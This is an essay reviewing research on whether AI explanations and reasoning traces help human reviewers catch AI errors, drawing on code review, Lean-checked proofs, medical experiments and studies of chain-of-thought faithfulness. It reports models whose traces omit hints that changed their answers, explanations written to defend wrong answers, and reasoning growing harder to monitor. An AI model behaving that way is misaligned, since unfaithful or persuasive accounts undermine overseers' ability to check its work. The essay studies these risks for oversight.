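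We should be careful about applying these results to code review. Participants were members of the public discussing subjects they couldn't easily investigate, and the models were instructed to persuade them. A coding agent normally isn't instructed to defend a bad patch, and a programmer can inspect the code. Explanations of patches may well be more reliable than arguments about conspiracy theories. These reasons for caution are strongest when the explanation makes specific claims, the reader can check them, and a false one would have serious consequences for the explainer, and weakest when the reader can judge only by how convincing the whole explanation sounds.

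### Which doubt does the explanation address?

An explanation can be true, relevant to the patch and well argued, and still have no bearing on the reason for the doubt. Philosophers of knowledge have useful terms for this. A *defeater* is a reason that removes the support for a belief, and John Pollock distinguished two kinds. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the belief is false, and an *undercutting* defeater is a reason to think the evidence for the belief doesn't support it. In Pollock's example of an undercutting defeater, something looks red, and then you learn that a red light is shining on it. It may still be red, but its looking red is no longer a reason to think so.

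If Sinan Can Demir had known that one agent ran both accounts in the GitHub malware case, he would have had an undercutting defeater. That fact would have given him reason to disregard the second review, but it would not by itself have shown that the code was harmful.

In the invoice example, the reviewer started with some reason to think the patch was right, because the agent had a decent record and the date fix looked sound. The unexpected login edit is some evidence against that belief. In its explanation, the agent grants that a stray edit would be worrying but says the date fix needs this one. If that is true, the edit is no longer a sign of trouble.

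However, the reviewer also knows that language models write paragraphs like this to defend bad edits. This makes the paragraph weaker evidence, so the reviewer's doubt returns almost to its original level, which in the worked example means 56% instead of 60%.

Testing the login on the patched shop would answer the doubt directly, with evidence that the edit works. Undoing the three lines could only weaken the reason for the doubt, by showing that the edit had a purpose. The reviewer would then be about as doubtful as before they noticed the edit, except that they now know that the patch changes the login code and that nobody has tested it.

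Suppose the agent had instead replied with a detailed and correct account of the date function. This would not address the reason for the doubt, so there is a limit to how much it could lower it. The patch is right only if the date fix *and* the login edit are both right. Say the reviewer thinks the login edit has a 45% chance of being right and, if it is, the date fix has an 89% chance. The patch then has a 40% chance of being right, which gives the original 60% doubt. If a proof that the date fix works gives no information about the login edit, it would lower the doubt to 55%, and further evidence about dates could not lower it more.

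A reviewer who writes down the reason for a doubt before asking about it can check whether the reply addresses that reason. This check catches replies that change the subject, but it can't show whether a relevant explanation is true. Safety engineers use defeaters, which are specific reasons a claim might be wrong, in a similar way when they argue that a system is safe.

### Explanations that a reader can check

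Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps someone decide whether to accept an AI's answer only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. In their clearest example, an AI system states that a maze has a path from its entrance to its exit. Given only that statement, a person must either trust the system or solve the maze. If the system also draws the path, the person can trace it and see whether it runs through a wall.

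An unbroken path drawn through the maze has an exceptionally high likelihood ratio as evidence that the maze has a way through, because no system can draw such a path if there isn't one. A path that hits a wall shows that the explanation is bad, but there may still be another way out.

A small change to the question can make an explanation inadequate for checking the answer. If there are three exits and the task is to say which has the shortest route, a path to the recommended exit doesn't show whether the other two are closer. Fok and Weld expect that people would do better if the system drew the shortest path to each exit. This is a conjecture, but it agrees with the argument about selection, which is that the reader needs to see what the system could have left out.

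Most explanations in the research Fok and Weld review don't let the reader verify the answer. A system that classifies film reviews, for example, might highlight the words that influenced it most. Fok and Weld describe a review that praises a film's special effects and theme but ends by calling the film terrible. The system wrongly classifies the review as positive and highlights the praise. The explanation looks reasonable because the highlighted words are positive, but it leaves out the final verdict, which would have settled the question. By contrast, if someone asks where Albert Einstein was born and the system highlights "born in Ulm" in a trusted source, the reader doesn't need to check further.

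They collected 29 comparisons from earlier studies and noted whether a person with the AI did better than either alone.

| Could readers verify the answer from the explanation? | Comparisons | Person and AI together beat both alone |
|---|---|---|
| **No** | 24 | 3, but no clear credit to the explanations |
| **Yes** | 5 | 5 |

In the three exceptions, people working with the AI did better than either alone even when they saw only its recommendation and confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing. The pattern fits the thesis very well, but the studies' results were already public when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification, which may make the fit look better than it is. Also, only five comparisons fall on the favourable side, and written rationales appear in both rows. In a fairer test, someone would classify the explanations before anyone ran the experiment.

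Many researchers want explanations to be *faithful*, meaning that they describe how the system really reached its answer. For a single decision, Fok and Weld think faithfulness matters less than whether the reader can verify the answer. People often reach an answer by intuition and work out a justification later, and if the justification holds up, it doesn't matter that it came second. So the agent's paragraph about the clock function, even though it was written afterwards, would be quite useful if it named the function, gave the lines where both features call it, and included steps for making the login fail without the edit. The reviewer would still have to check those lines and reproduce the failure.

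An explanation can be useful by reducing the effort needed to check an answer. Fok and Weld suggest that even a drawing of 90% of the path through a maze might save enough effort to help. But some answers, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, can't be checked when the decision is made. No explanation can change that, so a persuasive explanation may be most dangerous for such decisions.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

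A mathematical proof should be the ideal explanation because the reader can check each step, but checking a long proof is slow and takes an expert. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), this creates a "trust bottleneck", because no researcher can personally verify every result. When OpenAI published its attempts at ten research-level problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), it wrote that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review".

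On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems. It withdrew three a day later. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. The Chinese finance site 金融界 reported in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026) that OpenAI also revised 14 others. The revisions included repaired proofs and corrected statements of results.

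When OpenAI released 722 AI math manuscripts, it warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors, as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*. People found mistakes in three of them in the first day, but that isn't an error rate, because it leaves out any mistakes nobody had found by then. The quality of the writing could not have warned anyone, because a proof with a sign error can read just as well as one without.

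The manuscripts are also a selection. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the 372 are roughly 9% of them. The selection makes the results more trustworthy if the company kept only those that passed a strict check, but if it kept the ones that looked most convincing, readers would be left with sound proofs and the most persuasive of the unsound ones.

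About 45% of the papers, but none of the three withdrawn ones, came with code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. Lean code comes close to the drawn path in the maze, because a false statement has no valid proof for the program to accept. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, relies on this in its *FrontierMath Erdos* benchmark, which accepts only formal proofs. It calls other ways of checking answers to such problems "far from reliable".

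A checked proof shows that the formal statement is true, but somebody still has to make sure that this statement matches the claim in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, illustrates this with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. The Lean version looks correct, but it allows a, b and c to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

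That slip would do little harm, because it makes the statement false, so nobody could prove it. A slip that makes a statement easier to prove is worse. In 2024 the mathematician Kim Morrison found one in a problem that the developers of the AI system DeepSeek-Prover had counted as solved. Morrison explained in a Zulip Chat Archive discussion, *DeepSeek-Prover* (2024), that the formal version had confused two square-root functions, so a trivial proof was enough, and that proof, though valid, did not solve the original problem.

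OpenAI's release contains a milder form of the same gap. Xena reports that of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not even state the paper's main result. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI described the code as accompanying the papers and did not claim that it proved the main theorem. Still, a reader who saw "checked in Lean" and stopped doubting the main theorem would have relied on evidence for a different one. *FrontierMath Erdos* avoids this by fixing the formal statement before the model begins, so the model can't prove a more convenient statement instead.

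The blog's author is just as careful about whether code runs at all. When Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked the author to look at 13 million lines of Lean. The author's computer ran out of memory, and the author told Anthropic that they couldn't endorse the proof until the code had compiled. The code compiled after Anthropic lent the author a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

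Checking the statement can be the harder job. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The statement alone requires about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author has not met anyone who has carefully checked the ones for the sporadic groups. The author writes that the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it. This is a respectable argument and the strongest form of the earlier objection, because most mistakes in the definitions would make the theorem false and so impossible to prove. But some mistakes could make the theorem true for the wrong groups, and somebody has to read the definitions to find those.

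## Do explanations make people accept wrong AI answers?

If wrong answers come with good explanations almost as often as right ones do, an explanation should change a person's mind only a little. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, and did not make the human-AI team more accurate than showing the recommendation alone.

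Later studies have used two designs. In one-step experiments, people see the case and the AI's advice together and give a single answer. Comparing people who saw explanations with people who didn't can show whether explanations increase overtrust, but not whether they make people drop doubts, because someone who accepts a wrong answer may never have doubted it. In two-step experiments, people answer before and after seeing the advice, so researchers can identify those who gave up a correct first judgement after wrong advice.

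### Medical students choosing a drug

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed of the two-step experiments. The participants were 257 medical students at a large Chinese teaching hospital. Each student read 15 short cases from a bank of exam questions and tried to pick the right drug for each patient from five options, for a total of 3,855 decisions. The advice came from GPT-4o, which got 73.4% of the bank's questions right. The students averaged 61.7% on a preliminary test.

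Students divided 100 percentage points among the five drug options according to how likely they thought each was to be correct. They predicted how much more certain the AI's advice would make them, then saw the advice and divided the points again. The payment rule rewarded honest probabilities. About half the students saw only a recommendation, and the rest also saw a paragraph of medical reasoning. For a 68-year-old man with a past heart attack, for example, the paragraph compared his cholesterol readings with the recommended targets and argued for starting a statin.

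When the AI was right, explanations raised the average probability that students gave to the correct drug from 87.4% to 93.7%. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered that probability from 14.3% to 9.4%. Since the AI was usually right, students who saw explanations did about 3.3 percentage points better overall.

These averages include many cases where the student and the AI agreed from the start, so an explanation could change little. The next table separates the cases by whether the student favoured the correct drug before seeing the advice.

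| Student's first choice | AI's advice | Final probability on the correct drug, no explanation | With explanation | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Right** | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% | +0.6 |
| **Wrong** | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% | +13.9 |
| **Right** | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% | −14.4 |
| **Wrong** | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% | −1.3 |

In the two middle rows, either the student or the AI was right, but not both. Explanations moved students towards the AI's answer by almost the same amount in both rows, so they made students follow the AI more without helping them tell when the AI was right.

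The third row also shows that explanations were only part of the problem. These students had initially favoured the correct drug, but after seeing a wrong recommendation with no reasoning, they gave that drug an average probability of only 35.7%, leaving most of their belief on wrong drugs. Adding an explanation made this worse.

Khanna and colleagues then split students by how accurate and how confident their first judgements were, to see whom explanations harmed most. Explanations did the most harm to students who were accurate but unsure. When the AI was wrong, students in this group who saw no explanation gave the correct drug 22.4% of the time, compared with 10.0% for those who saw one, a difference of 12.4 points. Among students who were inaccurate but confident, explanations lowered accuracy by only 3.7 points when the AI was wrong and raised it by 14.9 points when the AI was right.

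If this pattern is real, it is a problem for oversight, because we'd most want reviewers who know the subject and also know they might be mistaken. But the analysis was exploratory, and the difference between competent and less competent students when the AI was wrong could be due to chance. The 14.4-point loss among students who were right at first is better supported than any claim about which of them lost most.

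Explanations also left students more certain of their answers, which gave those who favored a wrong drug less reason to look anything up. The researchers measured certainty by summing the squares of the five probabilities. The sum is 1 for a student who puts everything on one drug and 0.2 for a student who spreads the points evenly. After wrong advice, the average was 0.840 without an explanation and 0.886 with one.

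Some students saw the AI's top two options with percentages, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another, instead of a single recommendation. Explanations of wrong advice lowered these students' performance by 6.6 points, compared with 3.1 points for students who saw a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty, which researchers often suggest as a way to keep people cautious, makes the harm worse.

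However, the underlying levels suggest that the percentages protected students somewhat and that adding an explanation removed part of that protection. When the AI was wrong, students who saw percentages and an explanation still gave the correct drug 11.6%. Those who saw a single recommendation gave it 7.3% with an explanation and 10.4% without. The percentages may have helped because the AI's second choice was sometimes the correct drug.

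### The persuasiveness weight

Khanna and colleagues express the effect of an explanation as an extra factor in Bayes' rule. Suppose the AI recommends drug B. If it is right with probability μ, and equally likely to name any of the four wrong drugs when it is wrong, then a student who reasons perfectly should update like this:

odds on B after the advice = odds on B before × 4μ ÷ (1 − μ)

With μ at 0.73, the last part comes to about 10.8. This is the likelihood ratio of a bare recommendation, and it is high because a wrong AI would have had four drugs to choose from. When there is also an explanation, the model has students multiply by one more factor:

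persuasiveness weight = exp(λq)

Here q is how good the explanation seems, from 0 to 1, and λ is how easily good explanations sway the student. The exponential function makes the weight 1 when q is 0, so it has no effect, and the weight grows as q or λ rises.

In an invented example, a student at first gives drug B a 10% chance, and a bare recommendation should raise that to about 55%. If λ is 1 and the explanation has a quality score of 0.7, the weight is about 2, and the student ends up at 71%. A weight of 2 is realistic for the cases of most interest here, because among students who were right at first and then received wrong advice, the fall from 35.7% to 21.3% amounts to halving the odds on the correct drug.

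The weight is a mistake only if explanations seem equally good whether the AI is right or wrong, as the model assumes. The correct weight would then be 1. Khanna and colleagues argue that a language model writes its explanation from the details of the case, without access to the true answer, so the quality of the explanation can't depend on the truth. But a hard case could lead the language model to both a wrong answer and a vaguer explanation. Some extra weight might therefore be justified, although the near-equal shifts in the two middle rows of the table suggest that students got little benefit from any such difference in explanations.

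The formula also can't represent an explanation that lowers trust, because the weight never falls below 1. It implies that a student who reads a self-contradictory explanation would trust the AI at least as much as if it had given none.

The researchers measured how far students overrated the AI by calculating, from each change of belief, the accuracy the student must have been assuming. When the AI was right and gave an explanation, students updated as if it were 88.2% accurate, about 15 points too high. Students who saw no explanation updated as if it were 83.9% accurate, so most of the overrating occurred even without explanations, which added about four points.

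The paper's dollar estimates are best ignored. It values giving all doctors explanations at $1.82 billion a year, based on 500 million diagnoses, $11,000 per error and a 3.3-point gain in accuracy, but multiplying those numbers gives about $182 billion, a hundred times as much. The paper also reports that explaining only to less competent doctors would be worth 43% more than explaining to everyone. That comparison appears to apply the gain among the less competent half to all doctors. Averaged over all doctors, the gain would be roughly half as large, which is less than the gain from explaining to everyone.

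### The same facts as highlights, a chart or text

That experiment didn't test whether the form of an explanation matters, because the students saw either a paragraph or nothing. Spillner and colleagues varied the form in their experiment on predicting which university students would drop out. Their 283 participants each judged 15 students, and the AI was wrong about four of the 15. One group saw no explanation. The others saw how much each fact about the student had counted towards the AI's prediction, shown as coloured highlights, a bar chart or text.

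ChatGPT wrote the text from the same figures that the chart used, and suggested why each one might matter. In one example, it presented an unemployment rate of 8.9 as a sign of a fairly stable economy, which might have helped the student find part-time work. The AI's prediction had not depended on any of this reasoning.

The researchers' statistical model estimates that a person with no experience of AI who saw no explanation had about a 36% chance of switching to the AI's answer (odds of 0.574). A text explanation multiplied those odds by 6.5, raising the chance to about 79%. The chance of switching therefore slightly more than doubled, although the paper describes people as "6.5x as likely" to switch, which confuses odds with probability. The estimate is very imprecise, since the true multiplier could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 22. Bar charts had a similar effect, while highlights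 had no clear one.

The table compares switch rates when the AI was right and when it was wrong, with the gap as a measure of discrimination.

| Who switched, and what they saw | AI right | AI wrong | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No AI experience, text** | 76.7% | 73.3% | 3.4 |
| **AI experience, text** | 51.1% | 36.9% | 14.2 |
| **AI experience, bar chart** | 53.0% | 59.0% | −6.0 |
| **Everyone, all conditions** | 48% | 34% | 14 |

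Participants without AI experience who read a text explanation switched about three times in four, almost regardless of whether the AI was right. Participants with experience did better with text, but the gap between their switching rates for right and wrong AI answers was no larger than the overall gap, so the text doesn't seem to have helped them tell right answers from wrong ones either. These are descriptive comparisons between small groups, made after the researchers had abandoned their original questions, and the bar-chart figure in particular may be noise.

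Many participants hardly read the explanations. In 44.8% of cases they spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice, even though a full text explanation was more than 200 words long. As an attention check, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling readers to choose the wrong option, and 87% of the participants who were shown it failed the check.

People who dropped a correct judgement may have read more than the 87% figure suggests, though possibly still not much. The hidden instruction came with the easiest of the 15 cases, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so people had little reason to read on. They spent nearly twice as long on the AI's advice when it contradicted them, and about four times as long when it came with a text explanation as when it came with none. The 87% figure therefore doesn't show that people change their minds because an explanation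 is present, whatever it contains.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, also counted how often people abandoned a correct first judgement for wrong advice. Their 200 participants sorted items by price with an AI's help, and some saw which features had influenced its answer. Participants who found the AI more transparent abandoned correct judgements less often, other things being equal. But they also tended to think the AI more competent and to hold it more responsible for the decision, and both views were associated with abandoning correct judgements more often.

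An explanation may therefore help and harm the same person at once, which might explain why studies disagree. This account is provisional, because the researchers assigned explanations at random but only measured attitudes. People who already trusted AI might both rate it as more responsible and follow it more.

### Experiments that record only the final answer

One-step experiments can't show someone dropping a doubt, but they are closer to ordinary use, where a chatbot gives its answer and its reasons together. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people difficult factual questions and showed them responses attributed to a fictional model called Theta. The researchers prepared the responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity so that they could vary whether the answer was correct, whether it was explained and whether it came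 with links to sources.

Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, both correct and incorrect. Sources were more useful. They reduced reliance on incorrect answers and increased it on correct ones, though the increase was smaller than with explanations. Both made people more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. That is worrying in the case of explanations, because people often start to pursue a doubt by asking a follow-up question.

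Some explanations also contradicted themselves. People relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation was inconsistent than when it had no explanation. Khanna and colleagues' formula rules out this result, but relying less on such answers is sensible, because a contradiction is more likely to come with a wrong answer. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and they also treated inconsistencies as a warning.

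So people do pay some attention to what an explanation contains, at least when they can spot the flaw without special knowledge. It is unclear how long this will protect them. Kim's participants noticed inconsistencies, but in Wen and colleagues' experiment, training on human approval made arguments for wrong answers more consistent.

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment, described in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, in which 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations, making 3,002 decisions. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely than those working alone to decide as the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejecting an idea.

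That 19% covers screeners with AI in general, so it doesn't measure what the rationales added. Both groups with AI help screened better than people working alone. Adding rationales made screeners follow the AI more often but didn't improve the quality of their screening. They followed it more when its rationale was persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria. The researchers also found signs that rationales might lead people to reject unusual ideas with high potential, an error that is especially hard to notice because a rejected idea is seldom tried.

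### Skin images, lay people and doctors

The largest recent study, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), compared lay people with doctors in two experiments on diagnosing skin conditions from photographs. *Nature Medicine* published it on 4 August 2026. In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether moles were harmless or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI was wrong about two of them.

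All participants saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a heat map of the parts of the image that influenced the prediction, others saw similar images with the same diagnosis, and others read an explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. Some participants judged each image before seeing the AI's prediction and others saw it immediately, so the study combines the two designs. The table shows the change in accuracy for each kind of help.

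| What lay people saw | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction only** | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| **Heat map** | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| **Similar images** | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| **Written explanation** | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Each row of the table shows more benefit than the row above it when the AI was right, and more harm when it was wrong. As with the medical students, the prediction alone caused most of the harm. Adding the written explanation increased the harm by 6.5 points, which is narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.035).

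GPT-4V's explanations described ambiguous features as if they were conclusive, but seldom invented features. In one case, the AI mistook an irregular but benign mole for melanoma, and the explanation pointed out that the mole's two halves did not match. The mole was somewhat asymmetrical, and asymmetry is a standard warning sign of melanoma. A dermatologist would know that some harmless moles are also asymmetrical, but a lay reader probably would not.

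Lay people also had trouble judging the explanations' quality. When the AI was right, written explanations helped them more than heat maps or similar images did, and the advantage was clearest for explanations that dermatologists had rated poor. People found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic, according to Zewe's MIT account, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, so a more hesitant model might have misled fewer people.

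The second experiment gave 153 primary care doctors the harder task of naming the condition in each image without a short list to choose from. AI help raised the share of correct first diagnoses by about 21 points, and wrong advice hardly lowered their accuracy, whatever explanation came with it. Xu suggests that experts test an explanation against what they already know. For a less experienced user, he says in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them."

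This may well be true, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Working alone, the doctors named the right condition only 11.5% of the time, so they had few correct judgements to give up. Their accuracy also can't show whether they resisted the AI, because a doctor who replaced a wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would score the same as one who ignored the AI. To see whether doctors dropped justified doubts, we'd need to know how often those who began with the right diagnosis abandoned it.

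The 320 medical students who saw the same images relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong, which suggests that experience gives some protection.

The study also found that doctors might lose that protection if they see the AI's view first. Xu and colleagues call a participant "deferential" if they got answers right only where the AI was right. Among doctors who read written explanations, the share of deferential participants was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's view came first. But the 153 doctors were split across eight conditions, with about 19 in each, so the difference amounts to about four people. The label is also unreliable for a task this hard. A doctor who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a three-in-four chance of missing all of the two or three cases where the AI's advice was wrong, and could easily look deferential.

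### Evidence on the other side

In some experiments, explanations have reduced overtrust. In five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the effort of solving the problem themselves and the consequences of being wrong. On hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers with an explanation than with the answer alone, but only if the explanation made the answer easy to check. People also relied less on wrong answers when a correct one earned them more money.

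These results are consistent with the other experiments if the effect of an explanation depends on whether people can check it. Most people can check a path drawn through a maze, but not whether a mole's asymmetry is the dangerous kind. Kim and colleagues' findings also fit, since readers can easily see a contradiction, and a link at least gives them somewhere to look.

A review of medical imaging research, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reports much more favourable results. Of 34 studies that measured effects on clinicians' decisions, 23 found that explanations had a positive impact, six had mixed results, four found no impact and one found a negative impact. Most of these studies probably involved people with relevant training, who are better able to check an explanation. However, a positive result overall doesn't rule out more overtrust when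 the AI is wrong. Khanna and colleagues' explanations also improved decisions overall. Only six studies in the review measured effects on safety, of which two found a positive impact, two found a negative one, one had mixed results and one found no impact.

Some differences that look large are also uncertain. In a 2026 paper by Cohen and colleagues, the two rates of recovery from AI errors were 16.2% and 37.5%, but according to the revised version, this difference was not statistically significant (p = .055). The result is close to the usual threshold of .05, so there may still be an effect, but this study doesn't establish it.

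People can also be too reluctant to change their answers. Researchers in Michigan found in 2026 that people discount an AI that disagrees with them, and Spillner's participants kept a wrong first answer about half the time when the AI had given them the right one. If people start out giving an AI's disagreement too little weight, an explanation that makes them more likely to accept its answer will correct many mistakes. It will also make them more likely to accept wrong answers, but the overall effect is not always harmful.

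### How large is the effect, and for whom?

When the AI was wrong, adding a text explanation to its advice lowered people's accuracy by about five points in Khanna's experiment and six or seven in Xu's. Among people in Khanna's experiment who were right to begin with, it lowered accuracy by 14 points. The effect may have been much stronger for Spillner's participants without AI experience, but that estimate is too imprecise to give a number. In both medical experiments, the AI's answer alone misled people more than the added explanation did.

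We can work out how accurate an AI must be before explanations improve decisions overall. If the effects stay the same as the AI's accuracy changes, the gains outweigh the losses in Khanna's experiment once the AI is right more than 44% of the time. For Xu's lay participants, written explanations beat a bare prediction once the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. Any AI worth consulting on these tasks would pass both thresholds. This is how explanations can raise average accuracy in many studies while also making the AI's errors harder to catch.

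Such an average treats every mistake as equally serious, but overseers often can't. In Khanna's experiment, the harm would cancel out the benefit if a point of accuracy lost on wrong advice mattered about three and a half times as much as a point gained on right advice. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, the lost point would have to matter about 24 times as much. The difference could be that large for the reviewer of the invoice patch, who loses a few minutes by questioning a good patch but could lock customers out of the shop by approving a bad one.

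The harm is best established for people who can't easily check the explanation, such as lay people looking at moles or students answering exam questions without reference books. It shrinks or reverses when a flaw is visible, a source is available or the answer is easy to trace. The evidence is least certain for experienced professionals. The doctors in Xu's experiment guessed too often for their results to reveal much, and none of these experiments tested programmers reviewing code they could run. The experiments also didn't test reasoning traces, which might be better evidence because they come before the answer.

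## Are reasoning traces better grounds for trust?

An explanation written after the answer can't have influenced it. A reasoning trace comes before the answer, and models that write one give more accurate answers, so the trace looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. Suppose the reviewer of the invoice patch could read the agent's trace, and it showed the agent finding the shared clock function, working out that the date fix would log customers out, and only then editing the login file. That trace would seem much better evidence than a paragraph the agent wrote after the reviewer complained.

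The style of a trace strengthens this impression. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) notes that traces contain plans, expressions of uncertainty and apparent realisations, such as "Wait, that's an aha moment I can flag here". A model can write reasons above its conclusion and still have reached it some other way, but these features tempt readers to treat the trace as they would a person's account of their own thinking.

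### Does a trace show what determined the answer?

A trace, like any other explanation, is faithful only if it reflects what determined the answer. Nobody can read a model's whole computation, so researchers often test faithfulness by introducing a cause they know about. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as the user's own opinion. If the model changes its answer, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful trace should mention it.

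In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether two models' reasoning traces mentioned hints that had changed their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful traces were longer than the faithful ones, so a trace's length is not a sign that it is faithful.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The range doesn't show progress since 2025, because only one of these models, DeepSeek-R1, was also in the earlier study. Young also found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. No single percentage deserves much weight, but every model sometimes left out a hint that had changed its answer. When the hint was about what the user wanted to hear, the models left it out nearly half the time.

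Another test is whether the answer depends on the written steps. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that in most general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary for the answer. In OpenAI's o4-mini, by contrast, 74% to 88% of steps were necessary on five of six tasks, though only 24% were on medical questions. The tasks included school arithmetic and judging the tone of reviews, which a strong model may be able to do without writing anything down. The written steps might matter more on harder problems.

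Even when some steps matter, readers may not be able to tell which. Levy and colleagues took traces from two models solving school maths problems and removed one sentence at a time to see which removals changed a later sentence. They asked 80 people to pick the influential sentence from four candidates. People were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

This test is slightly unfair to readers. In one example, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the later sentence gives the length of each sprint. The influential sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without it the model would have started planning instead. A reader who picked the sentence containing the 60 metres would have chosen wrongly despite understanding the arithmetic. The result is a good reason not to assume that a trace shows how the model works, but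 it doesn't show that people can't follow the argument.

Newer models also seem to need the written steps less. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that, without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take strong students about 40 minutes, while earlier models solved problems that would take those students about six minutes. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that better base models can do more reasoning without a trace, and they expect traces to become less revealing as models improve. If a model could have solved a problem without its trace, the trace is weaker evidence of how the model solved it.

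### Most users see something else

Many users never see the trace. *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveyed companies' documentation in May 2026, reports that OpenAI showed summaries of its models' reasoning and hid the traces. Anthropic could show the full text, a summary or nothing, and some of its models showed nothing by default. A model writes the summary from a trace that already exists, so the summary has some of the weaknesses of an after-the-fact explanation. For example, it may leave out something awkward.

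Using a keyword search, Young found that about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. Someone who read only the answer would usually not have known that a hint was involved. A summary of the trace might include the mention or leave it out.

Few people will read a full reasoning trace to the end. In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) report that one small model wrote more than 15,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on an average maths question. They built a tool that breaks a trace into labelled stages with short summaries, and in a study of 18 people it helped readers describe the model's strategy with less effort. They don't claim that the trace matches what the model computed, and the tool could also make an unfaithful trace easier to believe.

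### An experiment with exam problems

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) directly tested whether traces help people judge answers. The researchers showed high-school graduates problems in maths, physics and chemistry from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problems.

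Each person judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight problems, of which four answers were right and four wrong. They earned $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgement. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer, and the others also saw one of the following:

- R1's full reasoning trace
- a summary of that trace, written by GPT-4o mini
- a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct
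- arguments both for and against the answer

DeepSeek-V3, a different model, wrote the one-sided explanations and the two-sided arguments. For the one-sided explanations, it was instructed to explain why the answer was correct, even when it wasn't.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer only** | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
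| **Full trace** | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| **Summary of the trace** | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| **One-sided explanation** | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| **Arguments on both sides** | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and after-the-fact explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept more answers, right or wrong. Their figures for traces don't support this. Compared with the answer alone, the full trace raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged, so people distinguished right from wrong answers better. The resulting 21.0-point gap between the two acceptance rates is as large as the one for two-sided arguments.

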